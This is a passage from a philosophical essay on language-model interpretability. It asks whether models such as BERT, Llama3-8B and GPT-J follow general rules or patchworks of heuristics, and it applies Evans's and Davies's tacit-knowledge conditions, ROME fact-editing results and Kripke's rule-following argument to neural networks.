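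The difference appears when conditions change. If a road is closed, the right-turn habit may fail, while a map would let her find another way. BERT, an early language model, had a similar weakness in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that it tended to answer yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. This shortcut works for many pairs, but not for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". BERT failed on questions chosen so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

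A heuristic can explain success within the range of conditions where it holds. The examples above suggest that heuristics can't explain robust performance, meaning performance that survives small changes in conditions, but Yetman calls this argument too quick. The right-turn habit works from many different starting points, and BERT's shortcut works on many ordinary tests. Whether performance is robust depends on the task and on the range of conditions considered.

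The cases support this more cautious view. Othello-GPT handled a quarter of the game that it had never seen, apparently with the help of many local rules. Any one of these rules would fail almost everywhere, but enough of them together can cover a 64-square board. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would be enough for a board game, but see arithmetic as harder because no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result.

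Competence is open-ended, so whether partial rules can explain it depends on how far each one extends. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with sums in the thousands, and a collection of only such narrow rules can explain reliable performance only over a limited range. Explaining competence at addition requires some rules that apply to numbers of any length, such as the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, along with something that determines the remaining digits.

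### Principled and shallow mechanisms together

Beckmann and Queloz expect to find both kinds of part in the same model. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
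- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that match the facts, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board.
- *Principled understanding* requires a circuit for a general rule, as in the modular addition network.

A model that reaches the highest tier on some task keeps its simpler methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in which memorised text, shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel and contribute to one output. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball" in particular.

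The best evidence that language models use a mixture of good and bad methods comes from logic. Researchers found a circuit in language models that follows the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. When they do, the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd.

Addition fits the distinction between a principle and a patchwork less neatly. Claude's last-digit rule holds for all whole numbers, so it isn't shallow, but it gives only part of the answer. The modular addition network, which Beckmann and Queloz treat as principled, also combines five partial calculations, none of them dependable alone, and they notice the resemblance themselves. That network looks principled because one formula describes all five parts, with only the frequency changing, while the heuristics in Llama3-8B need many separate descriptions.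 The distinction therefore depends partly on how briefly someone can describe what the parts do, and it may be a matter of degree.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model's success on a broad test is weaker grounds for trusting its next answer than a person's success would be, because the test doesn't show whether the model used a general principle or many heuristics. People also use shortcuts, they argue, but can override them and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. The orbit study supports their conclusion, since it found very accurate predictions alongside a meaningless law of force.

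### Explaining wrong answers

Describing a model as a patchwork of partial rules seems to help explain its mistakes. A model that followed the rule of addition would never add wrongly, so anyone who describes a model that way has to attribute its errors to something else. The partial rule "BERT answers yes when the words overlap" predicts that BERT will be wrong when the words overlap but the correct answer is no.

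GPT-J's errors in addition are a harder test. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other errors to involve a carry. This is evidence against the explanation that the model uses the school method and sometimes forgets to carry.

The helix offers a better explanation. On the circles of 2, 5 and 10, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 all share the same position, so only the circle of 100 and the line tell them apart. For 36 + 59, a model that added equally weighted cosines from the four circles, as the clock does, would give the right answer, 95, a score of 4. It would give 85 and 105 about 3.8 each, and 94 about 1.1. GPT-J's real scores are messier, but they tend to rise and fall every ten numbers. They also tend to be slightly higher for smaller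 answers, which fits the fact that more errors are 10 too low than 10 too high.

A patchwork like Claude's could fail in the same way. If it had only the estimate and the last digit, and the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. So an error of 10 is consistent with both accounts, though it is evidence against the school method.

Nikankin and colleagues' own study of errors in Llama3-8B is less specific. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors, but together the heuristics contributed slightly less towards the right answer. This helps explain why the model can fail, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

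So whether an account explains errors depends more on how exactly it describes the parts than on how many parts there are. A single rule is clearly better at explaining success on new cases. If a model adds every pair of numbers by rotating through the matching angles, it should get 92 for 12 + 80, just as it gets 95 for 36 + 59. With a list of heuristics, someone would first have to check which of them apply to 12 + 80 and whether together they favour 92 strongly enough.

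## Does a rule found inside a model count as something the model knows?

The modular addition network uses one method for every sum, while Llama3-8B seems to add by combining many narrow ones. Philosophers debated a similar difference decades before anyone could look inside a language model, when they asked what it takes for a person to know a rule they can't state. Some of their answers also apply to networks.

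### Chomsky's grammar and Quine's challenge

"John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" look alike, but every English speaker understands that others please John in the first and that he wants to please others in the second. Few speakers could state the rule behind this. Chomsky, who made such pairs famous, held that speakers have internalised a grammar and know its rules tacitly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that "tacit" distinguishes this knowledge from the ordinary kind. People can usually say what they know about Chicago, but they have little or no conscious access to what they know about grammar and can rarely put it into words.

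W. V. Quine objected in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) that two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. One grammar might build "the old man" by joining "old" to "man" and then adding "the". Another might join "the" to "old" first. If both allow exactly the sentences that speakers accept, what makes one of them the speakers' own?

A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. Quine could accept that speakers conform to both grammars. He said that a rule "guides" people only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides speakers. Chomsky needed a relation stronger than conforming but weaker than guiding in Quine's sense, and Quine wanted to know what evidence could show that it existed. The later debate uses "guides" in a broader sense, in which a rule guides a system if the system produces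 its outputs because of an internal structure that corresponds to the rule.

More examples of behaviour don't always help us choose between rules that a model conforms to. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might conform to both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. A picture of an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish them. But Quine's grammars agree about every sentence, so no further sentence could distinguish them.

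### Evans's language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans replied to this kind of challenge in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) with the example of a language small enough to describe completely. Wright sets out the example and then criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). The language has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

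One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one whole sentence. Another has 21 axioms. Ten specify what each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate means, and the last specifies that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate expresses. Both theories give the same meanings for all 100 sentences, so a speaker who perfectly understands the language conforms to both.

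Evans looked for the difference in what causes the speaker's judgements. He treated tacit knowledge as a disposition, by which he meant an underlying state that produces the behaviour, not just the pattern in it. To know tacitly that *a* refers to John is to have a state that combines with the state for any predicate to produce the right understanding of the resulting sentence. For example, combined with the state for *F* ("is bald"), it leads the speaker to judge that *Fa* is true if John is bald.

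The 100-axiom theory therefore credits a speaker with 100 separate states, and the 21-axiom theory credits the same speaker with 20, one for each word. In the second case, two states work together whenever the speaker understands a sentence, and each state is at work in ten sentences. The two kinds of speaker should differ in how they learn, forget and correct mistakes:

| | A speaker with 100 states | A speaker with 20 states |
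|---|---|---|
| Learning | Explaining 19 sentences teaches those 19 | Explaining the right 19 sentences can teach all 100 |
| Loss | Damage to one state removes one sentence | Damage to one state removes ten sentences |
| Revision | A correction changes one sentence | A correction about one word changes ten sentences |

The 19 sentences could be the ten about John and the nine that call the other named people bald. Together they contain all 20 words, so a speaker who has a state for each word can work out the other 81 sentences without help. If the speaker forgets the name *a*, they should stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once. If they find out that *a* refers to John's brother, their understanding of all ten should change together.

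The patterns of learning and loss can differ. A student might learn the 20 words from a dictionary, work out all 100 sentences overnight, memorise the results and forget the words. The student's learning would suggest 20 states, one for each word, but damage the next day would remove one sentence at a time, which would suggest 100. So success on new cases during training is weaker evidence about a trained network's present structure than an intervention on the finished network. Evans thought an account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright replies that scientists would use the evidence from learning and loss to choose among such accounts.

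Wright also points out that the shorter theory has 21 axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states, with none for the axiom about combining a name with a predicate. Martin Davies, another philosopher, discussed the discrepancy in a 1987 paper subtitled *Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?* The difference would matter if a single fault could disrupt all 100 sentences while leaving the state for every word intact. In a network, such a fault would be evidence of a separate component for combining words.

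Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the extreme case of a system with a separate state for everything it does. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever its partner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It could pass as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The machine follows English grammar in every conversation, yet if someone changed one stored conversation to include "The keys is here", it would still use "are" in all the others.

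### Davies's conditions

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies turned Evans's idea into three conditions that a network has to meet. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs stand for something. "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "Paris" both do.
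- *Causal systematicity*: when several input-output steps fall under one pattern, one internal component mediates all of them. This component is a common causal factor. The toy network would have one for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for prompts about the Brandenburg Gate.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that fall under one pattern share a property that determines how the network processes them. For example, the same unit might become active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. (The word "syntactic" here refers to a physical property of the input and has nothing to do with grammar.)

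Causal systematicity is the most important condition, and it has to be relative to a pattern. Block's machine uses the same search procedure for every conversation, and a computer uses the same power supply for every task. Neither counts as knowledge of a rule, because each affects all outputs alike. Budding therefore expects a common causal factor to take part in every step of the relevant type and in no others.

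By this standard, the modular addition network is a good candidate for tacit knowledge because it relies on the same ten directions in its activations for every sum. In Llama3-8B, by contrast, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 may be a common causal factor for subtractions in that range, but Nikankin and colleagues found nothing that mediates all the model's arithmetic. Any tacit knowledge it has would therefore be of many partial rules.

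Davies himself denied that 1980s-style networks could meet the third condition if they used distributed representations, in which a whole pattern of activity stands for each thing. The pattern for a word varies with its context, so "coffee" might produce one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have nothing in common, nothing ensures that the same component will process both, and the network has no common causal factor for coffee.

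*Connectionism, competence, and explanation (1990)* describes a standard view of connectionist networks that leads to a similar conclusion. On this view, a theory of competence in Chomsky's sense, such as a grammar, describes an idealised part of what a network does. The network conforms to the theory without being guided by tacit knowledge of it. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which a system, or one aspect of it, embodies that knowledge and is guided by it.

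Davies's denial has the uncomfortable result that a network that handles new sentences well lacks tacit knowledge, just like Block's machine, which can handle only sentences that someone has stored in it.

### Does closeness in meaning replace a shared property?

Budding thinks Davies's third condition is too strict for language models and replaces it with a weaker one. A language model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so their embeddings lie close together. Budding's condition only requires inputs with similar meanings to lie close enough together for the model to process them in the same way, rather than to share an identical property.

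Closeness alone can't ensure this. Suppose a model represents "drinking coffee" as (3, 0), "a cup of coffee" as (3, 4) and "drinking tea" as (1, 0), and a later unit responds whenever the first number is above 2. The unit responds to both coffee phrases but not to "drinking tea", although "drinking coffee" is twice as far from "a cup of coffee" as it is from "drinking tea". This happens because the unit uses only the first number, which is the same for both coffee phrases.

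Real embeddings have the same problem. They place words close together partly because the words occur in similar contexts, and people write about the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate in much the same way. The two landmarks may therefore be fairly close together, although the toy network needs a separate common causal factor for each. Closeness is also a matter of degree, and Budding doesn't give a threshold.

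Language models may meet Davies's strict condition, which would make the weaker one unnecessary for them. In a typical transformer, the embedding layer gives the word "coffee" the same list of numbers in every phrase, apart from any information about its position. The surrounding words change its representation only in later layers. The modular addition network also meets the strict condition, because each number has the same coordinates on its circles whichever number it is added to.

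The harder cases are inputs that share a meaning but no words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "*la dame de fer*" ("the iron lady", a French nickname for it). A feature might provide the property they share. If a later layer encodes "Eiffel Tower" as a direction, two patterns of activity can agree along that direction even if they differ in most other respects. Claude 3 Sonnet's multilingual feature for the Golden Gate Bridge seems to be an example. It appears partway through the model, not at the input, so Davies's condition would have to apply to internal states as well.

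Davies held that a network without syntactic structure can't be causally systematic. This implies that a causally systematic network must have some kind of syntactic structure, even if nobody has found it. Budding's case therefore depends mainly on whether researchers have found common causal factors in language models.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding cites as evidence *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added random noise to the representation of the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered correctly. Then they restored the original activations one location at a time. The locations that did most to bring back the correct answer included blocks of neurons in the middle layers, at the last word of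 the name ("Tower").

Meng and colleagues proposed that the representation of a name acts as a key, for which each of these blocks returns a value that includes what the model has learned about the thing named. To test this, they calculated a small change to one block's weights that would make the key for the Eiffel Tower return a value that leads the model to answer "Rome". They called the method ROME, short for "rank-one model editing".

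If the block is a common causal factor for the tower's location, the edit should change the answer to every prompt about where the tower is and leave other landmarks in place. The researchers tested thousands of such edits, one at a time, on the language model GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model behaved as described:

| | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Keeps the old answer for similar subjects |
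|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After ordinary further training on the new fact | 100 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training taught the model the new fact but also made it place many other landmarks in Rome. ROME avoided most of these errors. The edited model also used the new fact in longer texts. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

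Budding concludes that the block functions as a kind of common causal factor, and that the evidence for tacit knowledge in language models is convincing but preliminary. Her dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, extends the argument to two intervention-based methods and finds evidence of this strength for at least one of them.

The scoring was lenient because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and a third answer might have been more probable than both. A more serious problem is that the reworded prompts still contained the subject's name. The edit takes effect when the model reaches the last word of that name, so we should expect it to work in any sentence that includes it. The result is good evidence that the model handles the name "Eiffel Tower" in a shared way across sentences, but weaker evidence that one component stores the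 tower's location.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found another reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. If a fact is stored in a particular layer, edits to that layer should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared how strongly the restoring method linked a fact to a layer with how well edits to that layer worked. The method's results hardly helped to predict which edits would succeed, and researchers could change a fact by editing layers where the method had suggested that little was stored.

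An edit can therefore work without changing the component that produced the original answer, so its success doesn't show which component that was. Budding acknowledges this problem and suggests that facts may be spread over several layers, in which case the restoring method would find only part of the common causal factor. A better test would block the suspected component in an unedited model, then check whether it loses the tower's location in every sentence but keeps everything else.

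### Why Stich and Evans would not call it knowledge

Even a perfect common causal factor might not count as knowledge. Stephen Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), argued that the states behind our grasp of grammar differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, but they can't report their rules of grammar. Beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English, Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes that the rule is part of English, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is at work only in the part of her mind that processes sentences, she won't draw that conclusion, however often she uses the rule.

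Evans made a similar point with the example of a rat that avoids a food that made it sick. In Wright's retelling, saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the fact that the rat now avoids it. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use the belief in countless ways, such as keeping the food away from her family or taking a little each day to build up resistance. The state behind a speaker's grasp of the name *a* is more like the rat's, since it serves only to interpret sentences that contain *a*. Evans called such states "tacit knowledge" but did not think they were beliefs.

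A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is, in the ordinary sense, should be able to draw conclusions from it. If the model is edited to place the tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and infer that visitors would need some Italian. *MQuAKE* (Zhong et al., 2023) tested edits with questions that require combining several facts. Before editing, the language model GPT-J answered about 43% of the questions correctly. After some of the facts were changed with the editing method ROME, GPT-J could repeat about 91% of the changed facts individually, but it correctly answered only about 8% of the questions that depended on them.

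Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found similar failures in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives an actor a new son, the actor's other children should gain a brother, but editing methods often failed to produce such consequences. Writing the new fact into the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Meng and colleagues had themselves noticed that edits work in only one direction. Editing what a model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked about landmarks in Seattle.

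These results show that an edit usually doesn't create anything like a belief. We can infer less from them about the facts a model learned in training. GPT-J answered 43% of the original questions, so it could combine its original facts to some extent, and models' success with facts written into prompts suggests that they can draw many of the conclusions when they get the information in the usual way. The edit may have changed one route to the answer and left others alone. Either way, the reworded prompts tested only one of the many uses that a belief would have, so the evidence for a common causal factor is not yet evidence for belief.

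Stich's condition about awareness is harder to apply to a model. Gurnee and colleagues published work in 2026 on verbalizable representations, a phrase that suggests internal states a model can report. Such states would bear on the half of Stich's objection that concerns awareness, but they would not show that the model is conscious of anything. They might also fail to combine with the model's other information.

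It also matters whether a model reports a fact or the rule that produced its answer. A model that says "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has reported a fact, but the debate over grammar is about the rules that produce such answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The mechanisms they had found inside it work differently, so the rule Claude could put into words was not the one it had used.

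Chomsky later offered "cognize" to anyone who objected to the word "know", but he kept the claim that speakers have the rules in their minds. A different objection applies to that claim.

### Respecting a grammar without representing it

Michael Devitt argues in *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that linguists describe the sentences people produce, and that rules for sentences need not be rules in anyone's head. He compares speakers to honeybees. A bee that has found food dances in a pattern whose angle indicates the food's direction. Biologists can work out the rules of the dance by watching many bees, but how a bee manages to dance correctly is a separate question. Whatever goes on inside the bee only has to "respect" the rules, meaning it must produce dances that obey them.

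A system's behavior could match a rule in several ways. The system might contain a statement of the rule and read it, as a computer reads a program. It might have the rule built into its structure without any statement of it, as a simple pocket calculator does. Or it might work by different rules that happen to give the right results.

Devitt's argument is strong against inferring that a grammar is represented in the mind because the grammar is successful. It is weaker against Evans and Davies, who never required a statement of the rule. Tacit knowledge as they describe it is close to the calculator case, and they ask for causal evidence that would distinguish it from the case where other rules produce the behavior.

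The modular addition network shows why that evidence has to be detailed. Its answers fit the usual two-step rule of adding and then subtracting 113 where necessary, but its rotations involve no separate subtraction. So it would be wrong to say that the network tacitly knows the two-step rule, even though it uses the same components for every sum. If it tacitly knows a rule, the rule is about combining angles. To discover this, researchers had to work out what the common causal factor does, not just that it exists.

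### What the word "knowledge" adds

Wright raises the objection that matters most for interpretability. Suppose evidence from learning and loss shows that a speaker of Evans's language has one state for each word. Wright asks why we should describe this with a theory about what the words mean. We could keep the list of 100 sentences and add causal facts, such as that one state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. Together, these would cover everything Evans's evidence supports. "The speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John" would then be another way to describe the common causal factor.

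The reply is that the shorter theory predicts more. Suppose the speaker learns an eleventh predicate, which means "is tall". The theory implies that the speaker will now understand ten new sentences, and that the one with *a* will mean that John is tall. The list contains none of these sentences. The causal facts imply that the state for *a* will be involved in understanding one of them, but not what it will contribute. Predicting that requires the supposedly idle description of the state as standing for John.

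This argument supports describing what a state contributes, but not calling it "knowledge", since we would make the same prediction if we said only that the state makes the speaker interpret *a* as a name for John. And even if researchers have worked out what the state contributes in the cases they tried, that might still leave open what the system should do in others, a problem Saul Kripke pressed.

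For language models, then, the conditions for tacit knowledge are useful, but the label adds little. They require one component to be responsible for a whole pattern of behaviour, with limited effects outside it, which is more than a probe or a single ablation can show. But Davies does not require the common causal factor itself to have a meaning, so a network could meet all three conditions before anyone knew what the factor did. Calling it tacit knowledge then would explain no more than calling an attention head the "carry head" because the model needs it for carrying. A description starts to explain when it lets someone derive answers that nobody has yet measured. The claim that a block of neurons stores the Eiffel Tower's location predicted most answers to reworded questions correctly. But when later researchers derived further consequences from edits of the same kind, the model usually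 got them wrong.

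## Can a model's inner workings settle which rule it is following?

Researchers can describe what a model's component contributes in every case they have tried without settling what it should contribute in the next one. Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Using addition as his main example, he asked what fact about a person makes it true that they are adding rather than following a different rule that has given the same answers so far.

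Kripke took the problem from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He gave the argument to an imaginary sceptic and did not claim it as his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him describing it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quaddition", or "quus", rather than addition. Quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both rules. The number 57 is only an example, since everyone has done a finite number of sums and the sceptic can always choose a limit above any number they have added.

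The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why Kripke took this suggestion seriously, even though he called it "absolutely wild". The suggestion is logically possible, so some fact about you ought to refute it. The sceptic does not doubt arithmetic or your memory, and lets you appeal to anything in your past behaviour or your mind. If you still can't find a fact that shows you meant addition, there was no such fact. The same would then be true of what you mean by "plus" today.

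The sceptic can also reinterpret a method. Suppose you reply that you learned a method for adding rather than a list of answers: to add two heaps of marbles, you push them together and count the result. The sceptic can answer that perhaps by "count" you meant something that matches counting for small heaps and always gives 5 for large ones. If you explain "count" with a further instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that as well.

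### Why dispositions don't settle it

A better reply is that you mean addition because you are disposed to give the sum, including for pairs of numbers you have never met. Kripke's sceptic has three objections:

- *Finitude*: your dispositions run out. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.
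- *Error*: people are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a different function, and 28 is the right answer.
- *Normativity*: a disposition concerns what you will answer, but what you mean by "plus" bears on what you should answer.

In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) answered the finitude objection by comparing people to a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it near a distant star, even though it would decay long before anyone got it there. Similarly, a person's answer to an enormous sum is the one they would reach by repeating procedures they are already disposed to use. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be near the star without changing, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to do the sum. A person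 with such a brain could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but that does not give them the potential to beat him now.

Jared Warren (2020) tried to solve the error problem by counting only the answers that people reliably give in normal situations, when nothing is interfering with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even then, a person might mean some quus-like function and give the ordinary sum by mistake. Warren seems able to exclude this only by building what the person means into his definition of "normal". *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) reports Andrea Guardo's related objection that Warren's theory gives no reason why people's dispositions to answer correctly, but not their dispositions to slip, should determine what they mean.

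### Kripke's doubt about linguistic competence

Kripke noticed that the argument also threatens linguistics. Chomsky's theory explains what speakers say by their competence, meaning the rules they have internalised. McNally and McNally, in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, quote a footnote in which Kripke considers what follows if statements about rule-following neither state facts nor explain behaviour. Linguists' use of rules and competence would then need "serious reconsideration", he wrote, even if the notions did not become meaningless.

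Chomsky considered this the most interesting general criticism of his programme and gave it a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He replied in part that the rules of a speaker's language describe a state of the speaker's language faculty and imply nothing about what the speaker ought to do. The faculty starts out with universal principles and some settings that experience fixes. One setting determines whether a verb comes before or after its object, and children who hear English set it to "before".

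McNally and McNally answer with a quus-like setting. Suppose an English speaker who has always put verbs first suddenly says "I the book to John gave". The speaker might have the normal setting and have slipped, or might have had the setting "verb first, except when talking about books" all along. Everything the speaker said before fits both settings, so McNally and McNally conclude that Chomsky can't identify a state that amounts to having the normal one.

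Their argument is convincing if speech is the only evidence. But a language faculty with an exception for books would presumably contain something that detects talk of books, and a scientist could in principle look for it. Researchers can do this kind of search in neural networks.

### A network with no untried cases

The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run it on all of them. This removes the finitude problem for this network, because the sceptic cannot point to an untried sum on which addition and a rival rule might give different answers.

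Testing the network on every input still can't tell us whether it follows one rule with errors or a different rule perfectly. Suppose someone damages the network so that it answers 16 for 60 + 70 modulo 113, where the right answer is 17, and gets every other sum right. We could say that it adds modulo 113 and makes one mistake, or that it perfectly computes a function that differs from modular addition for one pair of numbers.

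Knowing the mechanism helps somewhat. Researchers could show that the network still combines angles in a way that favours 17, and that the damaged weights push the answer to 16. But the damaged weights are as much a part of the network as the others, so it is unclear why the rotation should count as what the network is doing and the damage as interference. The same problem arises with the undamaged network. Its loss fell slightly when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from its scores, which is a reason to call the rest "noise". But the loss measures how well the network predicts the correct sums, so the label assumes that the network is supposed to add.

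A defender can separate the rotation from the damage without mentioning correct sums. A short description of the rotations predicts 12,768 of the 12,769 answers. The remaining answer, 16, needs its own description, so by this test it is an exception to the network's main pattern.

However, whether an answer fits a pattern doesn't determine whether it is a mistake. The shortest account of Smith's answers may be that she adds each column and never carries. Her answer of 28 fits that pattern, but it is still wrong if she is trying to add. BERT's word-overlap shortcut likewise produced wrong answers that fitted the main pattern in its behaviour. We can use the mechanism to identify which answers fit a pattern, but we need a separate standard to call any of them mistakes. Philosophers have looked for that standard in a community's practices and in biological function, among other places.

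### A machine that could add for ever

Ordinary addition applies to numbers of any size. A machine can add numbers column by column, from right to left. In each column it receives two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases (10 × 10 × 2). Researchers could check all 200, and then check that the machine repeats the same step in every column it has. They would then have good reason to expect correct sums for numbers it had never received.

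This is Blackburn's idea of repeating a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure already means following a rule, so Blackburn assumes what he has to explain. His idea works better for a machine than for a person, because researchers can describe the machine's step purely by its causes and effects, without assuming that the machine follows any rule.

But no machine can repeat a step for ever. Suppose this one has only two columns and loses any carry from the second. For 60 + 70, it outputs 30. That is an error if this is an adding machine that has run out of room, but correct if it is a complete machine for addition modulo 100. The wiring is the same in both cases. An engineer who attached a third column would get 130, but this supports the first description only if the missing column was a limitation rather than part of the design.

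Kripke made a general argument of this kind about machines, which Buechner (2012) presents in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. A program is an abstract object that physical machines carry out imperfectly, because parts wear out and memory fills up. An apparent breakdown could also be the normal running of a machine that computes something else. To idealise a machine is to describe what it would do without its breakdowns and limits. According to Kripke, we can do this only if we already know which function the machine computes, so we can't use the idealisation to find out.

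Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the standard account of physical computation can avoid this criticism without circularity. One way to try this is to define normal operation in physical terms, such as a voltage within a certain range and no melted parts. Because these conditions don't refer to addition, we could ignore an overheated chip's answers without first deciding what it computes.

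Such conditions do not help with the two-column machine, which answers 30 when every part is working normally. To extend it, we have to imagine new parts, and the parts we choose determine which function the extended machine computes. The same difficulty arises with language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limit on how much text it can process, so a claim about how it would add numbers of any length is partly a claim about a bigger transformer that nobody has built.

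### Can simplicity choose the rule?

The best reply to the sceptic is that a quus machine, unlike an adding machine, has to detect numbers of 57 or more and switch its answer to 5. If researchers trace the whole mechanism and find nothing that does this, addition is the simpler account of the machine. The sceptic can make the limit larger than any number the machine can handle, but then quaddition includes an exception that corresponds to nothing in the machine.

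Kripke rejected simplicity as a way to settle which rule someone is following. He argued that we can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. He also argued that you know straight away that 125 is the answer to 68 + 57 that fits what you mean by "plus", without looking for the simplest theory of your past answers.

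David Lewis (1983) developed a version of the idea that avoids the first of these criticisms. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation of a person assigns the most natural ones that fit the evidence. Simplicity then helps determine what someone means, as well as helping us discover it. Quadding requires a person to do something different once the numbers get large. Lewis called it "worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition needs an extra "or".

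Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Others object that a speaker can't consult facts about naturalness, so these facts can't guide anyone's use of a word. Reiland accepts this objection for the meanings of words, because people use words intentionally, but denies that it applies to what a mental state represents, because the mind doesn't choose its basic representations for reasons.

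By the same reasoning, the objection should not apply to a network's internal states, because nobody needs to explain how the modular addition network immediately knows what it means by a symbol, or how its rule justifies its answers from its own point of view. Simplicity is therefore more promising as a way to interpret a mechanism than as a way to explain what a person means.

I think simplicity is enough to reject quus as a description of a machine whose workings we understand, but it does not settle every case. Addition modulo 100 has no odd exception, and it describes the two-column machine at least as simply as "addition without enough room". Simplicity also does not solve the normativity problem. If the simplest account of a network is that it rotates through the matching angles, we can predict its answers, but we cannot conclude that it ought to give them.

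### What happens when the numbers get longer

In their paper *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training data corresponds to a person's past use of "plus". Correct answers to new test questions only add more cases to a finite list, so they do not establish that the model has learned the general rule. Barman, Naim and Asher want researchers to also test for abstraction, which replaces particular quantities with variables, and recursion, in which a model applies a rule repeatedly to its own results.

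They began with addition. They gave six language models further training on sums up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. They also trained versions with extra structure, such as number features that make the last digit and rough size of each number explicit. One version of Qwen3-0.6B instead had labels that showed which column each digit belonged to. The table gives the percentage of sums that three of the models got exactly right:

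| Model and longest numbers in training | Extra structure | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Number features | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
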